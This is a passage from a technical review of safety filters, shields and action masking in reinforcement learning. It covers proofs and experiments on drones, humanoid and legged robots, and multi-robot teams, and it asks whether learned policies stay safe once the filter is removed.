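The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that neither the filter nor the environment changes during training. Rewards must also be bounded, and every episode must start in Ω*. Convergence also depends on the usual conditions for each algorithm, such as sufficient exploration. These conditions are easier to meet when the algorithm records proposed actions rather than executed ones, because the agent can safely try every proposal.

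"No loss" means no loss compared with the best policy that never fails, so staying off the edge in case B still lowers the cart's reward by 0.09.

### Oh and colleagues' experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot environments. In *Goal*, a small car drives to a fixed point inside a walled square with four pillars. In *Circle*, the car follows a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Crossing a wall or hitting a pillar is a violation.

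The car's observations contain at least 40 numbers, too many for an exact calculation of Ω*. Oh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that avoids failure and a function that estimates how safe a state is. From these they built two filters:

- The *value-based* filter uses the learned safety estimate to decide whether to override an action.
- The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the proposal only if the car can come to a stop without a violation. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so this filter is valid even though the fallback policy is learned.

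They trained SAC behind each filter. The baselines were SAC without a filter, in episodes that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected amount of violation. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered versions and ordinary SAC reached similar returns, while CPO took much longer to reach them. On Circle, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the other methods and ended with a higher return, even after CPO had trained to convergence. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevents a lot of useless exploration on Circle, where pursuing reward often takes the car towards the wall. On Goal, the direct route is often clear.

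The theorem guarantees only that a perfect filter does no harm in the long run, so it does not explain the higher return with filtering on Circle. Unfiltered SAC had probably converged to a suboptimal policy.

These comparisons don't count the training needed to make the filter. Its safety policy trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies, and presumably caused many simulated failures. The same filter can serve any number of tasks in one environment, so this training doesn't have to be repeated for each task. But a designer with a single task and no simulator could not expect the savings that the Circle results suggest. Oh and colleagues also tried several strictness settings for the value-based filter and kept the ones with the highest return and fewest violations, which makes that filter's results look somewhat better.

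### Limited training time and imperfect filters

The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. Two perfect filters can differ a lot in practice. In case B, the cap changes a proposal of 0.41 to 0.4, which earns −0.09, while the filter that stops the cart changes it to 0, which earns −0.49. The best possible reward is the same with both filters, but a policy that still explores around 0.4 loses much more reward with the one that stops the cart. The flat regions described earlier can also keep an algorithm from reaching the optimum.

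The theorem also doesn't bound the loss from a slightly imperfect filter. If the filter rejects some safe actions, the loss may be small or large, depending on whether the best policy needs those actions. A filter that accepts some unsafe actions no longer guarantees safety during training.

### Why adding a filter after training causes chattering

The theorem also requires the policy to train with the filter it will use later. Adding a filter after training is simpler, but Gros and colleagues note that projecting a policy's actions does not generally give an optimal policy if the policy was trained without the projection.

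One visible result is *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly steers towards a limit and the filter repeatedly pushes the machine back. Suppose the cart can reverse and is 0.5 from the furthest safe point, and a policy trained without a filter always moves it forward by 0.3. After one step the distance is 0.2. The next move would overshoot, so the filter makes the cart reverse by 0.3, and the distance is 0.5 again. The policy then proposes the same command as before, so the cycle never ends. If the policy had trained with this filter, its training would have included the wasted steps, and it could have learned to move forward by 0.2 and stop.

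Simple projection would hold this cart at the limit, but on real machines, filters that make the smallest possible correction can also chatter. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that a filter that minimizes only the current correction may let a machine come very close to the limit and then have to correct it sharply. Sharp corrections can threaten safety as well as performance, because the filter's guarantee assumes that its model's error stays within a known bound, and rapid changes of command can produce larger errors.

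Their solution is a predictive filter that also counts the corrections it expects to make later. It chooses a sequence of safe commands u₀, u₁, … that minimizes

w₀ · ‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w₁ · ‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … over M steps

where π(xⱼ) is the command that the policy would propose j steps later, according to a simulation, and the weights w shrink with time. With M = 1 this is an ordinary predictive filter.

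Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested it on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. A conventional controller was set to swing the drone 1.5 metres to each side, but the filter allowed only 0.75 metres. Near the limit, the drone oscillated over an average of 16.3 cm with the ordinary filter and 3.6 cm with M = 10. The new filter made smaller but more frequent corrections, intervening on 194 of 497 steps instead of 76. In simulation, it needed about 60 percent more computing time. It also has to simulate the controller's future commands, so it would not suit a drone with a human pilot.

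### Training a drone with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, changed the training instead. They tested three modifications, separately and together:

- filtering the actions during training
- subtracting the squared correction, times a weight, from the reward
- starting every episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan

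These *safe resets* exclude starting states that satisfy every limit but are already hopeless, such as a drone flying too fast towards the boundary.

They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie along a figure eight. The maximum return was 250, but perfect tracking would have violated the position limits, which were 5 percent smaller than the figure, so the task is a mild version of case B. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states. The table shows the returns and how much the commands changed from step to step, both measured with the filter on. A lower rate of change is better because it indicates less chattering.

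| Training | Return | Rate of change of commands | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

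The clearest benefit of filtering is that there were almost no violations during training. The few violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the filter would always find a solution. The final tests with the filter on had no violations.

The improvement in return is less certain. The best filtered version earned about 7 percent more than training without a filter or penalty, but only 2 percent more than training with a violation penalty, and the returns had standard deviations of about 14. Chattering also fell when the agent trained without the filter but was penalized for violations, so penalties seem to account for much of the smoother flight. The separate tests also suggest this, since the correction penalty made flight smoother and raised the return, while filtering removed most violations and safe resets sped up learning.

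Versions with both filtering and safe resets needed a tenth as many steps to reach 80 percent of their final return, and 40 percent as many to reach a return of 200. But each step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve an optimization problem, so reaching 200 took roughly twice as much computing time as without the filter. The trade-off is better when the steps themselves are slow. In a more detailed simulator, the filter added only about 14 percent to the time per step, and on a real drone, flying time would matter more than computing time.

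The experiment also gives an idea of how much performance drops when the filter is added only after training. The policy that trained without a filter or penalty scored 222.1 when tested without the filter and 200.2 with it. Training with all three changes recovered more than half of that loss. At least some of the remaining loss comes from obeying the limits.

The policies tested on a real Crazyflie were trained in the more detailed simulator, with added noise and random variations in the drone's dynamics. Each policy flew five times, with a maximum return of 375. The filtered policy with a weight of 1 earned 316.1, compared with 263.5 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty. The policy trained with a violation penalty of 1 earned almost as much as the filtered one, 311.7, and flew more smoothly. During training, violations occurred on 6.3 percent of steps with the filter, 14.3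 percent with the violation penalty, and 47.7 percent with neither.

### Learning the filter and the policy together

Both drone filters need a model of the machine. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn the filter from experience while the task policy is learning. A safety critic Q_harm(s, a) estimates the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action a and then does its best to stay safe. Harm is a number that is positive when the robot breaks the safety rule, for example by entering a protected area. A second network acts as the filter and corrects the proposed action. Its training minimizes

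‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max(0, Q_harm(s, executed) + δ)

Here δ is a safety margin, and λ increases during training so that safety takes priority over keeping corrections small. If no safe action exists, a projection has no solution, but this formula still leads to the action with the least expected harm. PPO trains the task policy through the filter using only the task reward, with no penalty for corrections.

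Zhang and colleagues also removed the training through the filter to measure its effect:

| Task | Return, trained through filter | Return, not trained through filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | −220.6 | −230.5 | 100% and 97.5% |
| Car on a circle | 19.2 | 9.0 | 100% and 98.4% |

The reward in the first task draws the point mass out of its safe zone, as in case B. The best possible controller earned −219.4, so the policy that trained through the filter lost very little. The second task comes from the same benchmark family as Oh and colleagues' Circle task. In that second task, the policy that did not train through the filter earned less than half as much, though its results varied widely over only three runs. A new policy that trained through a finished filter earned 18.5 on the car task, which supports Oh and colleagues' suggestion that one filter can work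 for several policies.

On both tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with PPO plus a harm penalty, a simplified control barrier function, and two methods that build safety into the policy's objective. None of these matched FAITH's return while staying fully safe.

They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk at a commanded speed without entering protected areas. A policy with no filter was safe in 80.4 percent of episodes and earned a return of 2,428. FAITH was safe in 99.95 percent and earned 2,365, or 97 percent as much. Adding a barrier filter to the unfiltered policy matched FAITH's safety rate at the filter's stricter settings, but the return was at most 2,182. A looser setting earned 2,362 and was safe in 99.71 percent of episodes, which is about ten more unsafe episodes than FAITH out of 4,096.

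When a strong push hit the robot at the start, FAITH was safe in 85.5 percent of episodes, compared with 84.5 percent for the best barrier filter. Its return was much lower, 80.0 compared with 115.5, because it had learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear. Zhang and colleagues accept the lower return because they count harm to people as unsafe and falling as safe. They also ran demonstrations on a real humanoid but reported no statistics for them.

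FAITH does not make training safe, because its critic needs examples of unsafe steps. Its filter also changes while the policy learns, which violates one of the assumptions in Oh and colleagues' proof. Zhang and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee for the learned filter.

### Filters in competitive games

A competitive game is a harder test of final performance because an opponent can exploit an overly cautious policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

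Wu and colleagues extend Oh and colleagues' theorem to such games. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players have perfect filters, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both are restricted to safe strategies. The argument is similar to the single-agent one. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, the filter would allow the switch, so the players would not have been in equilibrium in the filtered game.

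The S2C (Safety to Competence) method first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies with that filter in place, against each other and earlier versions of themselves. The robots use the same filter after training.

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that trained without a filter. They also tested each of these with S2C's filter added only at deployment, which makes eight baselines. The table gives the results without and with the added filter, averaged over five training runs per method:

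| Training method | Games won | Games without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% |
| Fixed violation penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% |
| Adaptive violation penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% |
| S2C, trained through the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Adding the filter made all four baselines safer, but none came close to S2C's win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

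The late filter hurt performance more in a second version of the game, which had one attacker and one defender. The strongest baseline, which ended each episode at the first violation, won 68.1 percent of its games without the filter and 46.0 percent with it, and the filter did not make it safer. S2C won 77.5 percent.

Wu and colleagues also measured how easily an opponent could exploit each policy in the first version of the game. The strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points against S2C and by at least 54 points against every baseline. They chose the opponents from the nine methods in the tournament, so an opponent trained specifically to beat S2C might do better. Even with the filter, S2C violated the safety rules in about a tenth of its games.

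A real robot played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a person. S2C scored in seven attacks and defended successfully in seven rounds, while the best baseline scored in five and defended successfully in six. The baselines in these trials had no filter, so only the simulated games separate the benefit of training through the filter from the benefit of simply having one.

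## Is the policy safe when the filter is removed?

Wu and colleagues kept the same filter on their robots during and after training, and they call this critical to their method. A designer may still want to remove the filter after training because it takes computing time, may need measurements that the finished machine can't make, and lowers performance if it is too cautious. But the safety proofs in the previous section apply to the executed action F(s, a), not to the proposed action a. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the unfiltered policy therefore does not inherit the guarantee.

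### Three reasons for failure

When training never penalises a policy for proposing unsafe actions, the policy can learn unsafe behaviour that the filter hides. In case B, where the reward favours moving towards the edge, a policy that settles on 0.9 earns the best possible reward while the filter caps its commands at 0.4. Without the cap, its first command near the edge sends the cart over.

A correction penalty helps, but it may not be enough to make the policy safe. In the earlier example, a penalty weight of 1 led to an average proposal of 0.47, which still sends the cart over the edge without the filter. A weight of 10 lowered the average to 0.37, which is safe only once the policy stops exploring.

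*Missing states* are situations close to failure that the filter kept out of the training data. Suppose a filter always stops a car one metre from a wall. Without the filter, a small steering error can bring the car within half a metre of the wall, where the policy has never driven. The policy still outputs a command there, but that command was never tested in training. A policy can fail this way even if nearly all its proposals during training were safe.

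*Reliance on corrections* develops when overrides help the agent do its task. In the earlier example where the filter replaced unsafe commands with random safe ones, the cart in case A earned more by triggering the filter than by proposing 0.4. A driving policy could similarly learn to accelerate into every bend because the filter always brakes in time. Reliance gives the policy a reason to make unsafe proposals, whereas hidden costs only leave it with no reason to avoid them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it, though they don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on.

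### Measuring filter dependence

A policy is *filter-dependent* if it behaves safely only while the filter is present. Researchers measure the override rate with the filter on and the violation rate with it off. The override rate can be measured safely on a real machine, but measuring the violation rate means letting the machine crash, so most evidence about violations comes from simulations.

If the filter never intervenes during a run, a deterministic policy would take the same path from the same start without it. But even if the filter overrides only 1 percent of steps at random, about 63 percent of 100-step episodes contain at least one override, and a single missed correction may be enough to cause a crash.

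A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean danger either. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained policies, with and without a safety layer, to fly a simulated drone through mazes by imitating an expert controller. The layer moves each proposed acceleration into an ellipse of safe ones. They then tested each policy with the layer on and off. The table shows how many flights out of 108 reached the goal and how many hit a wall; the rest ran out of time.

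| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

Policies that trained with the layer reached 24 to 36 fewer goals when the layer was off. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, so counting only crashes would have missed much of the policies' dependence on the layer. All six crashes happened at the same bend and came from one of the three training runs, so they are closer to one fault than to six independent ones. The network was still commanding forward acceleration before the bend, and the layer had been doing the braking.

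The training objective penalized the difference between the filtered action and the expert's action. It gave a tenth as much weight to the difference between the network's proposed action and the expert's, so proposing too high a speed added little to the loss as long as the filter slowed the drone down.

Even with the full training set, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals, yet the drone hit no walls in these mazes when Findeisen and colleagues switched the layer off. The ellipse contains only accelerations that meet a cautious safety condition, so an acceleration outside it does not necessarily lead to a crash.

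A policy can crash without a filter simply because it is a poor policy, so the policies trained without the layer are an important comparison. They had no crashes in the first set of mazes, but in 72 further mazes, the ones with the smallest training set hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. A test of 108 flights can easily miss a failure rate of about 1 percent.

### Removing the filter from a team of robots

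Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) test hidden costs and missing states most directly, in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They have a practical reason to remove the filter, which has to check every pair of robots to prevent collisions. A team of 20 has 190 pairs. Computing one joint correction for a team that size takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands, and requires every robot's position and proposed action. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and can run on what that robot senses nearby.

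The simulated robots are discs with a radius of 15 cm in an arena measuring 10 by 10 metres, with two or four round obstacles. They start on a circle and each has to reach the opposite side, so they tend to cross in the middle. This resembles case B, because the direct route leads towards the other robots and the obstacles. The command sets a robot's velocity in one version and its acceleration in the other, where a robot needs time and space to stop.

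A policy can go through training without a collision and still be unsafe without its filter. In one method, a control barrier filter corrects the actions of a team of agents during training. Gadipudi and colleagues, who developed the method, recorded no collisions in any of its training runs. In some of these runs, they also tested the current policy without the filter every 10,000 steps. Early in training, it collided in almost every test episode.

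They then compared five ways of training three acceleration-controlled robots among four obstacles. The table shows the results without the filter over 300 episodes each, including a harder test with 16 robots and two obstacles. The first number is the percentage of episodes with a collision, and the second is the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
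|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| IQL | 8.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| SAC with distillation | 0.0 / 95.4 | 13.0 / 99.6 |
| IQL with distillation | 0.0 / 93.4 | 7.0 / 99.6 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 / 93.2 | 2.0 / 92.6 |

SAC trained on its proposed actions, with the filter as part of the environment. Because the filter replaced dangerous proposals with safe actions, both produced the same outcomes (action aliasing), and the critic could not learn that the dangerous proposals were worse. Without the filter, the policy brought every robot to its goal but collided in 98.3 percent of episodes, so a count of goals reached would not have revealed the collisions.

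### Learning only from executed actions

IQL (implicit Q-learning) is a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded experience. Gadipudi and colleagues use it because it never asks the critic to rate an action that no robot has executed. It has three parts:

1. A value network V(s) learns how good a state is. If the critic's value for a recorded action is higher than V(s), the error counts with a weight of 0.7, and otherwise with a weight of 0.3. V(s) therefore leans towards the better recorded actions.
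2. The critic Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s′), where a is the executed action.
3. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those for which Q(s, a) exceeds V(s).

If the cart's policy proposed 0.9 in case B, this method would train it to output 0.4 instead. Gadipudi and colleagues also give steps on which the filter intervened up to six times the normal weight. SAC, by contrast, moves its policy towards proposals to which its critic assigns high values, even if the filter would replace them.

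The drop from 98.3 to 8.0 percent suggests that hidden costs caused most of SAC's collisions. The test is imperfect because IQL differs from SAC in more than the recorded action. In particular, IQL's policy imitates recorded behaviour instead of searching for actions with a high estimated value.

### Teaching the policy about near-collisions

Missing states could explain IQL's remaining collisions. The filter kept the robots apart, so the data contained few examples of what to do when two robots are about to collide. With 16 robots, these situations are much more common, and IQL collided in every episode.

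To fill this gap, Gadipudi and colleagues *distill* the filter into the policy, meaning that they train the policy to reproduce the filter's output. At every update they generate 256 states:

- 40 percent are artificial near-collisions, with robots less than 60 cm from an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it
- 30 percent come from the recorded experience
- 30 percent are recorded states with random changes to positions and velocities

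In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that steers towards the goal and around obstacles. The filter corrects this action, and the policy learns to output the corrected version. Training also penalizes the policy if its own action breaks the filter's constraints. No robot executes these actions, so the policy can learn about near-collisions without risking a collision.

With three robots, every version with distillation had zero collisions in 300 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. Distillation fixed SAC as well as IQL, so it does more than supply missing states. It also trains the policy directly on which action to propose, which removes the hidden costs in the states it covers. Because distillation does both, the experiment shows that it works here but doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

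Distillation alone had the lowest collision rate with 16 robots, 2.0 percent, but fewer robots reached their goals. Distillation copies the corrected simple controller and has no reward signal to help it improve on that controller. When IQL was added, almost every robot in the larger team reached its goal, but the collision rate rose to 7.0 percent.

### From training loss to collision probability

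Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that the distillation loss limits how unsafe the unfiltered policy can be. The main result applies to robots whose commands set their velocity. For each obstacle, h is the robot's distance from a safety margin around the obstacle. The filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α = 3 per second. A robot 20 cm from the margin may therefore approach it at up to 0.6 metres per second.

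The proof links four quantities:

distillation loss → label error → excess approach speed → distance from the margin

The *label error* e is the difference between the policy's action and the filter's corrected action. The distillation loss is essentially its average square. The *excess approach speed* ν is the amount by which the policy breaks the filter's speed limit for one obstacle. If the corrected action obeys the limit, then

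ν ≤ e

For two robots approaching each other, the right side is √2 · e. The next step relates ν to the distance. With a time step Δt of 0.05 seconds,

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h − Δt · ν = 0.85 · h − 0.05 · ν

The factor of 0.85 reduces the effect of every past error by 15 percent at each step, so errors do not build up without limit. If a robot starts outside the margin and ν never exceeds some value v, then h never falls below −v/α. The margin around an obstacle is 7.5 cm wide, so the robot cannot hit the obstacle as long as ν stays below 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second.

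A trained network has no such limit on its worst error, because training controls only an average. That average covers the states used for distillation, while safety depends on the states the robots reach after deployment. The proof connects the two with a *coverage assumption*. For every set of states E and some constant C,

probability of being in E at deployment ≤ C × share of distillation states in E

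If distillation never sampled a region that the robots visit, no finite C satisfies this, and a low training loss gives no assurance there. If the assumption holds, then at each step

probability of hitting a given obstacle ≤ C · (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

where ρ is the width of the margin and the average is over the distillation states.

This bound is quite loose. One policy trained with five robots had a root-mean-square ν of about 0.05 metres per second. With C = 1, the bound is (0.05 / 0.225)², or about 5 percent, for one obstacle at one step. In the proof, the bound for a whole episode is this figure multiplied by the number of steps, which can reach 1,000, so it is far above 100 percent. In the tests, this policy collided in 0.7 percent of episodes.

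The theory is more useful for explaining what makes a policy safe. Its inequalities held in all 75 trained policies that Gadipudi and colleagues checked. Among the 21 policies that command velocity, the rank correlation between distillation loss and collision rate was 0.86. On the training scenes, they measured C under a weaker condition that is enough for the proof, and found it was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls but up to 8 for pairs of robots. These measurements require running the policy without its filter, so they can confirm coverage in a simulator but can't establish it in advance.

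No comparable proof supports the zero-collision results in the table, because those robots command acceleration. A similar bound exists for them, but its error term can use up most of the safety margin at this time step. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for these robots.

### Comparison with CBF-RL

The earlier method CBF-RL also trains with a filter and adjusts the reward so that the policy can work without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues compared the two methods on policies that sense only nearby robots and obstacles. Each entry again gives the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

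| Robots / obstacles | Command sets | IQL with distillation | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | Velocity | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.3 |
| 3 / 2 | Velocity | 0.0 / 100 | 5.7 / 37.7 |
| 3 / 4 | Velocity | 0.0 / 95.4 | 4.7 / 0.0 |
| 1 / 4 | Acceleration | 0.0 / 100 | 2.7 / 99.0 |
| 3 / 2 | Acceleration | 0.0 / 100 | 22.7 / 99.3 |
| 3 / 4 | Acceleration | 0.0 / 93.4 | 44.0 / 11.4 |

The new method had no collisions in these 1,800 episodes. However, with three robots and four obstacles, its policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7.3 percent of episodes with velocity commands and 8.3 percent with acceleration commands, because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles. The policies with local sensing waited instead, and some of their robots did not reach their goals.

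CBF-RL was developed for single robots and worked well with one. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted it to teams and chose its reward weight by testing three values, with one training run each. With four obstacles, the adapted version reached at most 13 percent of the goals even with its filter on, so its main problem there was learning the task. The setting with three robots, two obstacles and acceleration commands gives a fairer comparison, because CBF-RL reached nearly every goal there. It still collided in 22.7 percent of episodes.

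### Larger teams and real drones

A policy trained with three robots can control a larger team without retraining, because its network accepts any number of neighbours. Gadipudi and colleagues tested teams of up to 20 robots and saw no collisions with eight or fewer. With random starting points and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1 percent up to 16 robots and reached 3.3 percent with 20. On the circle, where all paths cross, collisions appeared with more than 12 robots.

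Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight on distillation from 10 to 100. In the original test with three robots, none of the policies had any collisions. With 16 robots on the circle, the collision rate was 36.0 percent at a weight of 10, 7.0 percent at the standard weight of 50, and 1.3 percent at 100. Having no collisions in familiar conditions therefore gave little indication of how the policies would behave in more crowded ones.

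The policies also controlled groups of three and five Crazyflie drones without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones reached their goals without touching anything. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so these flights did not test the policies with onboard sensors.

### A shield that fades out

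Carr, Junges and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents learn in six small grid worlds that they can only partly observe. In one, a rover must reach a corner without running out of fuel, and in another, the agent must slip past a faster robot. The shield masks unsafe actions. Carr and colleagues switched it off after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.

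The table shows the average number of violations across the six worlds for REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient algorithm from earlier. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Carr and colleagues conclude that the agents remain safe after initial learning with a shield, so a designer can eventually disable it. That fits their results when the shield is removed gradually, but not when it is removed suddenly. In the sudden case, the shield allowed no violations while it was on, so all 1,867 must have occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, or nearly one for every two episodes. Carr and colleagues also write that an agent is "overly reliant" on the shield when it disappears suddenly.

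The agents also kept learning after the shield was off. When one took an unsafe action, it received the penalty that the shield had previously prevented, so it could learn to avoid that action. Removing the shield gradually lets agents learn this way while the shield still blocks most mistakes. The 27 violations during learning partly reflect this remaining protection, so the 5 violations after learning are better evidence that the policies had become safer.

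This approach requires a few real violations, so it would not suit a robot that must never hit a person. Carr and colleagues suggest disabling a shield when it is too conservative and some violations are unfortunate but not critical.

### Policies trained with action masks

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tests an agent after removing its filter, without any further training. The agent harvests resources in a simple strategy game. For each command, it first selects a cell on the map, but usually only two cells contain a unit it can control, out of 576 on the largest map. During training with PPO, a mask limits the agent to valid units.

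The masked agents learned the task on every map. The table shows their average return before and after Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, alongside the return of agents that never had a mask. The result for the agents that never had a mask is the best from four penalty sizes for invalid actions, including zero. A game lasts at most 200 steps.

| Map | With mask | Mask removed | Never masked | Empty or invalid cells selected per game, mask removed |
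|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 150 |

Agents trained with the mask still earned a substantial return after it was removed, and on the three larger maps they did far better than agents trained without one. Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with masks can still behave usefully without them.

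Without the filter, at least three quarters of the agents' commands on the two largest maps were invalid, which shows how much they had relied on it. The game ignored these commands, and the agents lost a step each time. If each invalid command had sent an agent off a cliff, the same policies would have failed almost immediately.

The mathematics of masking explains why the invalid choices return. A policy network gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of an invalid action with a very large negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four equally likely actions. If the agent takes the first one and receives a reward of 1, the update to the four scores is

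without a mask: (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

with the third action masked: (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The zero means that this step does not push the third action's score down. When the mask is removed, the action again has the probability its score implies. The network still learns something about valid choices from other states, since about a quarter of the unmasked commands on the largest map selected a valid cell, compared with 2 in 576 by chance.

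The agents that never had a mask are also a weak comparison, because they hardly ever found a reward on the larger maps. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes another problem with unmasked training. When the algorithm lowers the score of an invalid action in one state, the change can spread through the network's shared features and suppress the same action in unvisited states where it is valid. The mask-trained agents' large advantage may therefore reflect how badly unmasked training went as much as how little the mask-trained agents depended on the mask.

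### Why the results differ

The contrast is partly due to how serious a mistake is in each task. Huang and Ontañón's agent can waste most of its moves and still harvest resources, but Gadipudi and colleagues count a single collision as a failure. Their SAC policy also looks excellent when judged only by the goals it reached.

Further learning after removal also matters, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. Carr and colleagues used the same tasks, shield and algorithm to test sudden and gradual removal, and gradual removal reduced post-learning violations from 502 to 5. Gadipudi and colleagues' policies had to work without the filter or further training.

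The learning algorithm also had a large effect. With the same robots and filter, switching from SAC to IQL reduced collisions from 98.3 to 8.0 percent. SAC credits the unsafe proposed action with the good outcome of the filter's correction. A masked policy never proposes the forbidden action, so it avoids this error, but it also doesn't learn that the action is unsafe.

The type of task probably matters too, though none of these studies isolates its effect. In a small grid world, a shielded agent can often stand next to a trap and learn which way to move from there. A control barrier filter slows a robot before it gets that close, so the robot's data contain fewer near-failure states. The robots' routes also cross in the middle of the arena, whereas in one of Carr and colleagues' worlds, the shield often did not restrict the agent at all.

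## Can the filter's safety be trained into the policy?

Gadipudi and colleagues trained their policy directly on the filter's corrected actions. Other methods also aim for a policy that can run without its filter, but they use the interventions differently. The table outlines five of them.

| Method | What the policy learns from | Tests without the filter or supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode | A penalty, then no further reward | Yes |
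| Barrier reward | A penalty that grows with the violation | Yes |
| Planned corrections | A penalty for the proposal, plus the outcome of a better action | Main results keep the filter on |
| Interventions as reward | A penalty, with no task reward | Main text does not specify |
| Gradual withdrawal | The supervisor's actions, with a shrinking weight | Supervisor's share reduced to under 1 percent |

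### Treating an override as the end of the episode

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed SAILR, a method that works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It needs a backup policy and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk that the agent will fail if it takes action a in state s and then lets the backup policy take over. The filter intervenes when the proposed action is much riskier than the backup policy's own action:

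Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup action) > η

The left side is the *advantage* of the proposal, measured in risk, and η is a small tolerance. Suppose the cart's backup policy has a 2 percent risk of failing from the current state. With η = 0.05, the filter allows a command with a 3 percent risk and blocks one with a 100 percent risk.

The advantage rule lets the agent keep exploring when intervening would hardly help. If the cart is already skidding and has a 90 percent risk of going over even under the backup policy, the rule still allows a command with a 91 percent risk. A simpler rule that blocks every action above a fixed risk, say 10 percent, would block every command in that situation.

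When the filter intervenes, the backup policy guides the real robot to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the proposed action earned −1 and ended the episode. Wagener and colleagues describe this as training in a *surrogate* problem, which is identical to the real one until the first override. The algorithm doesn't train the policy on the backup policy's steps, though it can use them to improve the risk estimate.

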